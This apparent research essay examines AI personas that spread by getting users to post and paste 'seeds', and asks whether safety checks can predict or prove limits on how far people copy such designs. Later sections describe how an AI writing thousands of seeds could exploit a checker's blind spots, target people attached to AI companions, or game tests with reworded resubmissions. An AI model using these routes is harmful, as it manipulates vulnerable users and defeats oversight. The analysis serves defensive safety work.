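Douglas borrows from biology the idea that the route of transmission affects how much harm a parasite does. A persona that spreads through a long private relationship needs a user who stays well enough to keep talking. One that spreads by getting its manifesto into training data needs the user only until the upload has finished. He made four predictions:

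- Within about a year, distinct strains should develop for different routes and audiences, such as one for Reddit and another for long private relationships.
- Features that help with copying, such as asking for continuity or spreading seeds, should persist, while spirals and alchemical symbols should be more likely to change.
- If AI companies suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months.
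- Cases should divide into very mild and very harmful ones, with fewer in between. He was particularly unsure about this one.

Douglas also described what would count against the first prediction. If the personas still had the same style, behaviour and audience in late 2026, selection had probably been weak. If individual personas used many routes at once, the comparison with parasites would be less useful.

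New varieties had appeared by the middle of 2026, but people had designed them. Pollak's *Spiralware* surveys a market of apps that offer spiritual awakening through AI, including imitations of famous gurus and chatbots that speak as the user's "higher self". One of the best known, The Architect, began in early 2025 as a free custom version of ChatGPT, which the entrepreneur Robert Edward Grant announced to his roughly 700,000 Instagram followers. It later became a paid feature of a streaming service. It reaches people through social media, subscriptions and organised pilgrimages, so it hasn't specialised in one route. It also appeared too early to descend from the seeds that spread from April. The apps show demand for this kind of persona, but Douglas predicted much more than that.

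Pollak still describes spirals as a common feature of awakened personas, which is mild evidence against the second prediction. Some features that Douglas expected to last did, but a shared tendency in the models would also have preserved them.

The third prediction has had a better test, because OpenAI did suppress the personas. According to *Persona self-replication experiment*, the company trained its models not to support them, then redirected suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally switched GPT-4o off in ChatGPT. The wave ended even though the seeds were still available. A commenter on Douglas's post also thought that new cases had stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone. Subtler personas may exist unnoticed, but a prediction that allows for this is hard to refute.

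The fourth prediction remains open because nobody has measured how harm is distributed across cases. The first could still look better if someone counted cases from the last months of 2026 and found distinct strains. Douglas had warned that strains might take longer to develop if the affected population stayed small, because there would be few rounds of copying for selection to act on. The population does appear to have stayed small, so we can infer little from the failure of his predictions so far about how selection would change a persona that spread widely.

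OpenAI was also in an unusually strong position to stop the spread. *Persona self-replication experiment* attributes the outcome to the company's full control over GPT-4o's weights, its willingness to train against the personas, and other developers not giving the personas somewhere else to run. If the personas had depended on an open-weight model, users could have kept running the copies they had downloaded.

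## How well can anyone predict what people will copy?

Suppose a checker had read the first seed for a Spiral persona before anyone posted it. The checker could have tried to predict whether a particular reader would paste it into a chatbot, or asked whether it would spread at all. Once a few dozen people had pasted it, the checker could have predicted how much further it would spread.

The decision to release a new design depends on whether it will spread at all. That is also the hardest thing to forecast, because there is no early growth to extrapolate from and nobody knows yet who the readers will be.

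### One reader

Predicting one person's choice is difficult even for someone who knows a lot about them. A program built to predict who would reshare a Facebook post did only slightly better than guessing. People reshared about once in every 79 exposures, so even someone twice as likely as average to reshare would do so only about once in 40.

Large groups are more predictable than individuals. If 100,000 people each have a 1% chance of copying a petition and decide independently, the number who copy it will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. A checker can therefore give a point estimate for a group if someone has measured how often similar people copy a similar request. For one reader, the evidence supports only a wide range of probabilities. The group estimate can also be wrong if people see what others have chosen, because their decisions are then no longer independent.

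### A cascade that has already started

Once a design has begun to spread, its early growth is a good guide to what will happen next. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied 150,572 Facebook photos that people had reshared at least five times. A program used each photo's first five reshares to predict whether it would reach ten. About half of the photos did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, while the program was right 79.5% of the time.

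The timing of the first reshares was the most useful information, giving 78.0% accuracy by itself. The photo's content and caption gave only 55.8%. Accuracy also improved as cascades grew, so it was easier to predict whether 25 reshares would become 50 than whether five would become ten.

Predicting whether a cascade will double is much easier than predicting its final size. At each size that Cheng and colleagues tested, about half of the cascades went on to double. If that held at larger sizes too, about one in 1,000 photos with five reshares would pass 5,000. The median photo in the study had about ten reshares, but a few had so many that the average was 61.

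The program was also more accurate on photos posted by pages, which belong to brands, celebrities and the like, than on photos posted by ordinary users (above 80% versus just under 70%). The figure for ordinary users is more relevant to chain letters and seeds, which depend on people passing them to each other.

Many of the photos had been uploaded more than once, so Cheng and colleagues could compare cascades with identical content. Typically, one or a few uploads of a photo got many reshares and the rest got few. After seeing the start of ten cascades of the same photo, a program picked the one that would become the largest 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Because the photo was the same in all ten, the program had to base its choice on other information.

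Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025), in *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, found a similar pattern in 46,578 memes, about 5% of which counted as viral. They scored predictions on a scale where a random ranking gets about 0.05 and a perfect one gets 1. Programs given only a meme's content scored at most 0.13. A program also given data on the author, the community and the first 30 minutes of activity scored 0.43, and with seven hours of activity it scored 0.80. Some of that improvement is expected because upvotes from the first seven hours count towards the final total. The doubling test on Facebook avoids this problem because its target rises as the cascade grows.

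A forecast for a cascade under way should therefore be a range with a long upper tail, and the forecaster should keep revising it. The forecast may also go out of date quickly. *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) predicts the shape of a post's growth on X but not its size. Even so, it states that its results apply only to the three months covered by its data, because X keeps changing the algorithm that selects what people see.

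### Eight histories of the same songs

We can't easily tell how much of a hit song's success was luck, because we see only one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created several. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

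Every world had the same songs and the same kind of listeners, and started with zero downloads. To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. For example, if a song had 8% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another, the difference would be six percentage points.

The worlds' results differed from each other more than those of random halves of the group that chose independently. They differed even more in a second experiment, where the worlds listed songs in order of popularity instead of in a random grid. Seeing other people's choices also made the most popular songs more popular and the least popular ones less so.

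Quality still mattered, if we measure it by a song's popularity among people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not have removed this uncertainty, since both were alike across the worlds.

Luck mattered less over time. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares the earlier and later halves of each world's downloads. In 15 of the 16 worlds across the two experiments, the later downloads matched the independent group's preferences better than the earlier ones did. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the first experiment and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the second.

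This is encouraging for forecasts based on quality, but it may not apply to designs that spread only when people pass them on. A song with no downloads stayed on the list, where the next listener could find it, whereas a petition that nobody forwards reaches no new readers, so bad luck at the start can permanently stop its spread.

### How much anyone could know in advance

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict the size of real cascades before they began. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015 with links to 100 popular English-language websites. A program learned from the first three weeks and made predictions for the last one. They measured its success by R², the share of the variation in cascade size that the predictions explained. (This has nothing to do with the reproduction number, R.)

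| What the program knew | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| The content, and how earlier tweets of the same link had done | under 5% |
| Basic facts about the author, such as number of followers | nearly 20% |
| The same facts, plus the author's usual number of retweets | 42% |
| Everything, for tweets with complete data | 48% |

Predictions based only on the author's usual number of retweets were almost as good as those based on all the information. This is a problem for someone checking a new design, because they can read its content but may have no track record to go on.

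More data might improve the predictions, so Martin and colleagues also simulated cascades on an artificial network where they knew everything except the outcome of chance events. When every product had the same R, set to match the average cascade on Twitter, knowing R and who started the cascade explained 93% of the variation. When R averaged 0.2 but typically varied by 15% between products, the figure fell to 60%, even though the forecaster knew each product's R exactly. This is probably because products with a higher R have larger cascades, whose sizes depend more on chance.

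Errors in estimating R made the predictions worse. For products with an R of 0.3, increasing the typical error from 20% to 30% reduced the share of variation explained from 80% to less than 60%. The simulation leaves out many features of real networks, such as tight groups of friends, so the exact figures may not apply to them. But it shows that predictions can be poor even when the forecaster has no more facts to learn.

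A safety check can often manage without an exact prediction. In the simple branching model, one starter leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − R) participants. Suppose a checker's estimate of R may be off by a fifth in either direction:

| Estimated R | Possible R | Average participants per starter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 to 0.96 | 2.8 to 25 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 to 1.08 | 3.6 to no limit |

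An error that hardly matters for a dull design makes the forecast nearly useless for one with R close to 1. So before release, a checker can at best put an upper limit on how far a design will spread, and only if R is clearly below 1.

A weak forecast can still have high accuracy. Fewer than 3% of the Twitter cascades reached ten retweets, so a program that always predicted fewer than ten would be right more than 97% of the time, but it would miss every design that a checker most needs to catch. Martin and colleagues criticise an earlier study that claimed high accuracy at spotting viral tweets, because a naive method did very well on the same task.

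Knowing what people are currently interested in has so far improved predictions only slightly. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026) compared Reddit posts with topics that were attracting sudden attention on Wikipedia. In a test on 118,331 posts, this information raised the prediction program's score by 0.003, to 0.358 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Asking simulated readers

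A checker could also use language models to simulate readers. The checker could then run the same release a thousand times, which is impossible with real people, and count how often the design takes off. This would give a range of outcomes that reflects luck, as in the music market, but the range would be useful only if the simulated readers influenced each other as real ones do.

Hashemi and colleagues tested this kind of influence by repeating the music experiment with 13 language models and 168,480 simulated participants. Each participant had a specified background and taste in music. Participants saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. As in the original experiment, participants could see earlier participants' choices in only some of the worlds.

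On average, seeing others' choices shifted the distribution of the models' recommendations about nine times as far as it had shifted people's downloads when the songs were in random order, and four times as far when they were in order of popularity. The simulated worlds also showed little sign of correcting themselves. A checker who relied on a simulated audience like this would probably expect too many lucky hits.

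The comparison isn't exact, because the models read lyrics while the human participants listened to music. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-5 came close to the human result when songs were ordered by popularity, and models with higher general benchmark scores tended to follow the crowd less. Newer models may therefore make more realistic audiences, but they could also follow the crowd less than people do.

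Researchers often don't test simulated audiences against real behaviour. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis", in which many studies only ask people whether the output seems plausible. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) argues that convincing simulated behaviour may not have the same causes as human behaviour. A better test is to change something for both simulated and real users and compare the effects. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) does this, using a field experiment with people as the standard.

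Hashemi and colleagues cite an encouraging 2026 paper in Nature by Ashokkumar and others, which reports that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. But a model that predicts people's average response almost correctly could still be badly wrong about a cascade close to the threshold.

### When an AI writes the design

All of these methods depend on new designs being similar to old ones. A capable AI might write something more persuasive than anything in the data, and recent experiments give some idea of how much more.

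*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 responses from British adults who talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, persuasive conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The paper estimates that the best combination of methods would move them by 15.9 points.

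Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and telling them to use plenty of facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points, and personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which suggests that a persona that can talk to its readers has an advantage over a chain letter. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that making models larger helped less and less for single messages (*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*).

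People can change their minds without copying anything, so experiments that measure actions are more useful here. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 people talked to an AI for an average of about seven minutes, and most of the AIs tried to persuade them to sign a real petition. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

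Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the effect on people's opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on whether they signed a petition (r = 0.05). Giving facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition. A design could therefore spread quickly among sympathisers without changing anybody's mind, and a test that measured only opinions would miss it.

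AI has also done better than professionals at raising money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. After a text conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p, compared with a conversation about something else.

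About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This fading may matter less for copying, because someone who forwards a petition today can't take it back when their enthusiasm wears off.

None of these experiments measured whether participants passed anything on. Suppose each signer of a petition sends 20 friends a link to an AI that argues for it, and one friend in ten starts a conversation. If the AI raises the share of those friends who sign and send out links themselves from 10% to 30%, then R, the average number of new signers each signer brings in, rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the petition still dies out. If one friend in five starts a conversation, the same improvement raises R from 0.4 to 1.2, and the petition spreads. Whether a more persuasive AI would make the petition spread therefore depends on how many people will talk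 to it, which the experiments couldn't measure because they all paid people to take part.

All eight strategies in the second petition study raised signing by 16 to 24 percentage points, so the best was only moderately better than the worst. The results so far don't suggest that an AI can persuade almost anyone to do anything. But the models in that study were used to win signatures, not copies. In the 2025 study of opinions, the researchers also trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive. A developer could train a model the same way to choose whatever gets the most copies.

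An AI can also produce far more designs than people have. Suppose one design in 5,000 has an R above 1. A record of 100 past designs would probably contain none, but an AI that writes 10,000 would produce about two. If it can test them on a good simulated audience, it may find those two. A checker could test designs on the same audience, but it has to be right about every design that gets released, because the AI needs only one to succeed.

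For a new design, the number of people each copy can reach is a firmer basis for an upper limit on R than any estimate of how persuasive the design is. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has paid too little attention to this number. The adoption probability can't exceed 1, so if each copy reaches half a person on average, R is at most 0.5. If each copy reaches 20 people, the checker has to show that fewer than 5% of them will copy the design to establish that R is below 1, and no forecasting method described here can reliably do that from the design alone.

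## How can a safety check take people into account?

Even a checker who can't predict whether people will copy a design may be able to prove that the copying will stay within a limit. In Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme, such a proof needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For an AI persona, the specification might require a probability of at least 99% that fewer than 1,000 instances will ever run. Ideally, the public would deliberate about such numbers. If the world model can't be exact, it should overestimate the possible effects where feasible.

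The main attempt to put this scheme into practice is a £59 million British government programme, according to the *Safeguarded AI* web page of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, says he cancelled an investment in specialised AI because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

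In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, his successor, Nora Ammann, reports that the £18 million went towards better tools for writing and checking proofs. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where it funds eight projects with £22 million, and has dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems. A smaller strand on society covers who should set the specifications and why anyone should trust a proof, but not what people will copy.

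### A loop with two kinds of copy

In a made-up example, each instance of a persona leads to an average of 0.3 posted seeds, and 200 people see each seed. Of these, 2% try it, and it works for half of those who do. One seed therefore leads to 200 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2 new instances. R for the full loop, from instance to seed and back to instance, is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If 4% of readers try the seed instead, R is 1.2. R reaches the threshold of 1 when 1 ÷ (0.3 × 200 × 0.5), or about 3.3%, of readers try it.

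A matrix keeps the two kinds of copy apart. Each row gives the average number of new instances and seeds that one instance or one seed causes directly:

| | New instances | New seeds |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 0 | 0.3 |
| One seed | 2 | 0 |

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the average factor by which the numbers change at each step in the long run. Here it is √0.6, or about 0.77. A full loop takes two steps, so the factor per loop is the square of the eigenvalue, which is again 0.6. If 4% of readers try the seed, the 2 in the matrix becomes a 4 and the eigenvalue rises to about 1.10.

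The matrix adds nothing to the multiplication above when there is a single loop, but it is useful when there are several routes. Suppose some readers also repost the seed without trying it, so that each seed leads directly to 0.5 more seeds. Neither route could keep going alone, since one has an R of 0.6 and the other 0.5. But with 0.5 in the bottom right corner of the matrix, the eigenvalue is 1.06, so the persona can spread. A seed and its reposts add up to two seeds on average, so each instance leads to 1.2 new ones. A checker who measured the two routes separately would have wrongly approved the persona.

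Without reposting, and with 2% of readers trying the seed, one instance leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 instances, including itself. The chance of 1,000 or more is then at most 0.25%, because a larger chance would by itself push the average above 2.5. The persona therefore meets the specification if 2% is right, but not if the figure is 4%. At that rate, if three instances in ten lead to one seed each and the rest to none, the persona has about a 9% chance of taking off.

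So the result depends on what the world model assumes about readers. There are at least five ways to treat them:

| Treatment of people | Result for the persona | What the result relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | R is 0, so it passes | Nobody posts or tries a seed |
| Let them do anything | R has no limit, so it fails | No assumption about people |
| Cap their copying rate from past data | R is at most 0.9, so it passes | New seeds and readers resemble old ones |
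| Model their incentives and beliefs | R is 0.6 now, but could rise to 1.03 | The model of people's reasons is right |
| Enforce a limit on copies | At most 999 instances run, so it passes | Nobody can get round the limit |

### Leaving people out, or letting them do anything

A world model that contains only machines has no user to post a seed and no reader to paste it into a chatbot, so every entry in the matrix is zero and the checker can prove that only one instance will ever run. Letting the AI post seeds by itself would restore the 0.3, but R would still be zero as long as no program tried the seeds.

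This proof is correct for a persona in a sealed laboratory, and a similar one could help show that an AI can't copy itself between computers. But it can't show whether the persona would spread on the Internet, because its conclusion is the same whether 2% of readers would try the seed or all of them. Counting the users as part of the persona wouldn't fix this, because that changes whether the persona counts as needing help, but not whether it spreads.

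Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the opposite approach, in which a world model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for all of them. This keeps the model readable, because listing what someone might do is easier than explaining what they will do.

If the set contains everything people could physically do, it includes a world where all 200 readers try every seed, so each seed leads to 100 instances. Users can also post as many seeds as they like, so R has no upper limit and the persona fails the check. But if the specification limits the number of copies, every other design that people can copy fails too, including a soup recipe, a hymn and the plan for a water heater.

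Comparing the outcome with a world where nobody released the design doesn't solve this. Ammann mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. But if we assume people might do anything, they might copy the recipe a billion times after a release and make no soup without one.

A checker can still run this test first, because a design that passes needs no study of its readers. For most designs, though, the set of behaviours has to be narrower. If it includes only behaviours where at most 3% of readers try a seed, R is at most 0.3 × 200 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.9, but the checker then has to justify the 3% limit.

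### A cap from past data

The most obvious justification for a cap is a record of earlier seeds. If no more than 3% of readers ever tried one, the checker might use 3%. With R at most 0.9, one instance leads to at most ten on average, so the chance of 1,000 or more is at most 1%, and the persona just meets the specification.

Testing the new seed itself would be better. If 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen readers try it, the estimated rate is 2%, and the checker can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 2.9%. If four of 200 do, the estimate is the same, but the upper limit is about 4.5%, well above the threshold.

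Either way, people's behavior may change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. This suggests a failure rate below one per million miles, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars. Readers could likewise become more willing to try seeds after a friend has met a persona they like.

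One precaution is to approve a system for a limited time and watch for signs that the world model is wrong. Suppose 1,000 instances are running and each loop takes a week. If R is 0.6, about 130 new instances appear in the fourth week. If R is really 1.2, about 2,070 do, so the mistake would be obvious within a month. A company could then switch off the instances on its own computers, but people would still have the seeds they had already saved.

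Search is a greater threat to the cap than slow changes in behaviour. Suppose the checker uses a model of readers to estimate how many would try each new seed. Of the seeds it approves, the model is right about 999 in 1,000 but badly underestimates the other one, which would spread. If someone releases an approved seed at random, the risk is 0.1%. But an AI system might write many seeds and release whichever approved one attracts the most users. That is likely to be one the model underestimated, because the others really are unappealing. A single error among the approved seeds is then enough:

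| Approved seeds to choose from | Chance that the released seed spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure that works well in normal situations to fail once somebody optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss it as a problem for safety specifications. It can happen even if the AI system has no information about the check and no goal of spreading. A company that picks the seed with the most sign-ups would make the same choice. If the system chooses designs by an unrelated criterion, such as the price of a water heater, the risk stays close to 0.1%.

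Repeated attempts can also defeat a well-run test. Suppose 4% of readers would try a seed, and the checker approves it if no more than two of 100 test readers try it. The seed has a 23% chance of passing by luck. A developer who submits five slightly reworded versions has a 73% chance of getting at least one approved. The checker should therefore count rejected versions too, and test the final choice again on new readers. These readers must be real people, because simulated readers may share the error that the search exploited.

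### A model of people's reasons

The 2% is an average over different kinds of reader. For example, 20 of the 200 readers might be attached to an AI companion. If three of them try the seed and only one of the other 180 does, that makes four people, or 2%.

Then an AI company announces that it will withdraw a popular model, and people who are attached to it start reading posts about personas. If they now make up 40 of the 200 readers, six of them try the seed, along with about 0.9 people among the other 160. The rate rises to 3.4% and R to 1.03, although nobody has become more likely to try a seed. Unlike a cap based on last year's readers, a model of people's reasons can predict this rise.

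Getting the reasons right is difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and they point out that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). They accept that a proof may have to combine rigorous models of machines with weaker ones of society. Among other things, they suggest having language models write the world model as a program with explicit probabilities, which human experts could then inspect.

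A model of people that is only roughly right may not help much. Carroll (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning About Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested AI agents that had to cooperate with a partner. A planning program that took its simulated partner into account did better only when it had an exact model of that partner. In a test with real people, agents designed to work with a simulated human also did better than agents trained only with copies of themselves, but the advantage was smaller.

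### Should AI systems model people at all?

An AI system that understands people may be harder to check. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) imagines asking an advanced AI to design a city's transport system. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good to human inspectors probably is good. If it also has a model of the inspectors, it may have found a design that merely looks good to them, which could be easier to produce than a good one. The paper compares this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, so that a better score shows less about what they know.

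They also argue that a system that models people accurately is only a small step from one that manipulates them. An AI can use the same knowledge to anticipate what its users want and to identify the mistakes they make and the loopholes they overlook. If a programming error gives the AI the wrong goal, the worst outcomes are more likely when it understands people well.

The invented persona shows how small the step can be from estimating R to increasing it. According to the model of readers, 15% of people attached to an AI companion try the seed. A checker can use this figure to estimate R, but an AI system can use it to decide where to post the seed. If it posts only where such people gather, R is 0.3 × 200 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 4.5.

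Kumar and Garrabrant don't think their case is decisive, partly because models of people are hard to avoid. A transport system is for people, so even stating the task reveals something about them. Turning a vague request into a precise specification also seems to require some understanding of the person making the request.

Another objection is that avoiding such models would rule out a valuable kind of human oversight. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, made this case to Garrabrant in a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). People who oversee how an AI reasons have to give it feedback, and the AI will learn about them from that feedback. Shah thought an AI's task mostly determines how much it models people, and he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Garrabrant was more pessimistic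 about oversight and thought that, after 20 years of effort, people might be able to tell whether an AI was thinking about physics or about humans, but not whether it was modelling humans honestly or in order to manipulate them.

Their dispute was about what an AI system should know, not what a checker's world model should contain. A checker who ignores people gives up knowledge that the AI being checked still has. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves expect that training an AI on human text and video makes it more likely to develop models of people, and today's language models learn from vast amounts of such text.

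The argument about audits does give the checker a reason to keep the model of readers secret from the system that writes the designs. Even then, a system that can submit thousands of designs and see which ones pass will gradually learn what the model fails to catch. Limiting the number of submissions would slow this learning and reduce the number of unsafe designs that pass by luck.

### Limits that don't depend on what people choose

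Another option is to restrict what people can do, so that the proof doesn't depend on what they want. If a website shows each seed to at most six people, R is at most 0.3 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.9 even if all six try it. But the 0.3 also depends on what people choose to do, and one enthusiast could post 50 seeds. A limit holds regardless of people's choices only if it covers every human step or applies directly to the total.

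Suppose the company that runs the model issues 999 electronic passes, each of which can start one instance of the persona once. If nobody can forge or reuse a pass, fewer than 1,000 instances will ever run, however popular the persona becomes. The checker then has to verify the program that issues and checks the passes. That is still difficult, but people have verified software before, which they haven't done for the psychology of Reddit users. Dalrymple and colleagues consider some similar devices relatively easy to specify, including AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time, and machines that cannot synthesise the DNA of certain pathogens.

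The weak point is deciding what counts as a copy. Users could avoid needing a pass by renaming the persona, describing it in their own words or running it on another company's model. A definition loose enough to catch altered copies would also block innocent conversations about spirals. For a water heater plan, there may be nowhere to put a gate, since anyone with the plan and some tools can build the heater. A fixed limit would also turn away everyone who asks after it is reached, however good their reason for wanting the persona.

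### What WhatsApp's forwarding limits achieved

WhatsApp has tried, on a very large scale, to slow copying by people. In 2018, it announced in *More changes to forwarding* that it would test a limit on how many chats a user could forward a message to at once. The limit would be five in India, and five later became the general limit. In April 2020, WhatsApp began letting users forward a message to only one chat at a time if the message had already been forwarded many times.

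WhatsApp can limit forwarding even though encryption prevents it from reading messages. According to WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*, each message carries a hidden counter that goes up whenever someone forwards it. The counter doesn't record who sent the message.

WhatsApp says total forwards fell by 25% worldwide after the earlier limits. If every message lost a quarter of its forwards, one with an R of 1.2 would fall to 0.9 and die out, but one with an R of 2 would fall only to 1.5. The stricter limit seems to have had a larger effect. The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020) reports the company's statement that the number of highly forwarded messages fell by 70% within about two weeks.

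Both figures come from comparing the periods before and after a change, without a control group, and the second is from the early weeks of the pandemic, when people's habits were changing quickly. The 70% is also a fall in messages with a high forwarding count. If someone saves a picture and sends it as a new message, the count presumably starts again, so the number of highly forwarded messages can fall further than the number of people who receive the picture.

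Neither limit guarantees an R below 1. At the time of the five-chat limit, a WhatsApp group could have 256 members, so a message to one group could reach 255 other people. If more than one in 255 of them forwarded it to another full group of new people, R would be above 1. If each person who forwarded it sent it to five such groups, R would be above 1 if more than one in 1,275 recipients did so. The limits also applied to each act of forwarding, so a determined user could forward the same message again.

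Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) simulated how different forwarding limits affect the spread of a message through networks of real public WhatsApp groups (*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*). The largest network, from India, had 5,839 groups and about 363,000 users. Lowering the limit from 256 chats to five slowed the spread by a factor of ten, and in some cases up to a hundred, but it didn't stop very appealing messages from reaching everyone.

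That last result follows largely from how the basic simulation works. People who have seen a message never lose interest and can share it at any later step, so a limit can only delay its spread. Real messages do go stale, and about 80% of the images that appeared in at least two groups circulated for no more than two days. Melo and colleagues therefore ran other versions, all with a limit of five chats. In one, the message expired after a fixed number of steps, and short-lived messages reached far fewer people.

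Another simulation used the timing of real images. The simulated message reached 60% of the Indian users within 200 minutes, but it took more than two weeks for over 80% of the Indonesian users to share it. A delay would probably prevent much more copying in Indonesia, where most messages would be forgotten by then.

Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Break the Chain*, analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups in Brazil that discussed politics. They found that users could easily share pictures and videos beyond WhatsApp's forwarding limits. When WhatsApp had marked an item as forwarded many times, 59% of its duplicates had no such mark, so a counter attached to each message evidently misses many copies of the same content.

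Organised groups can also split forwarding among many accounts, so a limit on each forward restrains them less. *From Fake News to Real Protests* (Kansaon, Melo and colleagues, 2025) found widespread coordination among accounts spreading news messages in Brazilian political groups. Some coordinated accounts also organised protests and attacks against election results.

WhatsApp's limits probably prevented a good deal of casual forwarding, which may be all the company wanted. But they make copying take more effort without capping the number of copies, so they can't by themselves support a proof. To include them in a world model, a checker would have to estimate how many people would bother to get around them, which again means predicting people's choices.

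### Can proofs cover social effects?

Some researchers doubt that proofs of AI safety will achieve much, even leaving social effects aside. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* notes that Shah had less faith in such proofs than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Garrabrant worked. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a more specific objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. The spread of designs through people seems a good example, since the same songs had very different success in separate groups of similar listeners.

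Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They are right, but the guarantee may become too weak to use. If between 1% and 5% of readers might try the seed, R is between 0.3 and 1.5, and the checker can't guarantee that the persona will die out.

They also argue that an AI has to predict the world well to carry out complicated and dangerous plans, so if such an AI is possible, a good world model must be possible too. This argument has some force against an AI that deliberately manipulates millions of people, but much less here, because a design can spread without anyone having predicted it. Whoever added a new ending to a chain letter in 1979 didn't need a model of its readers, and an AI can release 10,000 designs without predicting which two will spread.

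Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, though an explicit assumption can still be false. If a checker writes down "at most 3% of readers will try any seed", critics have a specific number to challenge, which they wouldn't have if the checker only said that the persona seems harmless.

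Ammann's revised plan is already cautious about this. It lists epidemiology and economics as possible applications, but the goal there is to make scientific models easier to inspect and use. The plan suggests that verification in these fields may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct. A consistent model of the persona's readers could still contain the wrong percentage.

The proof covers only part of the persona's risk. In the trial, 20 of 1,000 readers tried the seed, which gives 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 2.9%. If it is, the chance of 1,000 or more instances is at most 0.8%. Adding the remaining 5% doubt about the rate brings the total risk to roughly 5.8% at most. The specification allows only 1%, so the persona fails, even though the best estimate of R is still 0.6.

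A cleverer proof could reduce only the 0.8%. To reduce the 5%, the checker needs a trial with more readers. If 200 of 10,000 try the seed, the checker can be 99.9% confident that the rate is below about 2.5%. That brings the total risk down to about 0.5%, so the persona passes. But the seed works for half of the people who try it, so this trial would start about 100 instances. The checker would have to run it somewhere the readers couldn't post seeds of their own.
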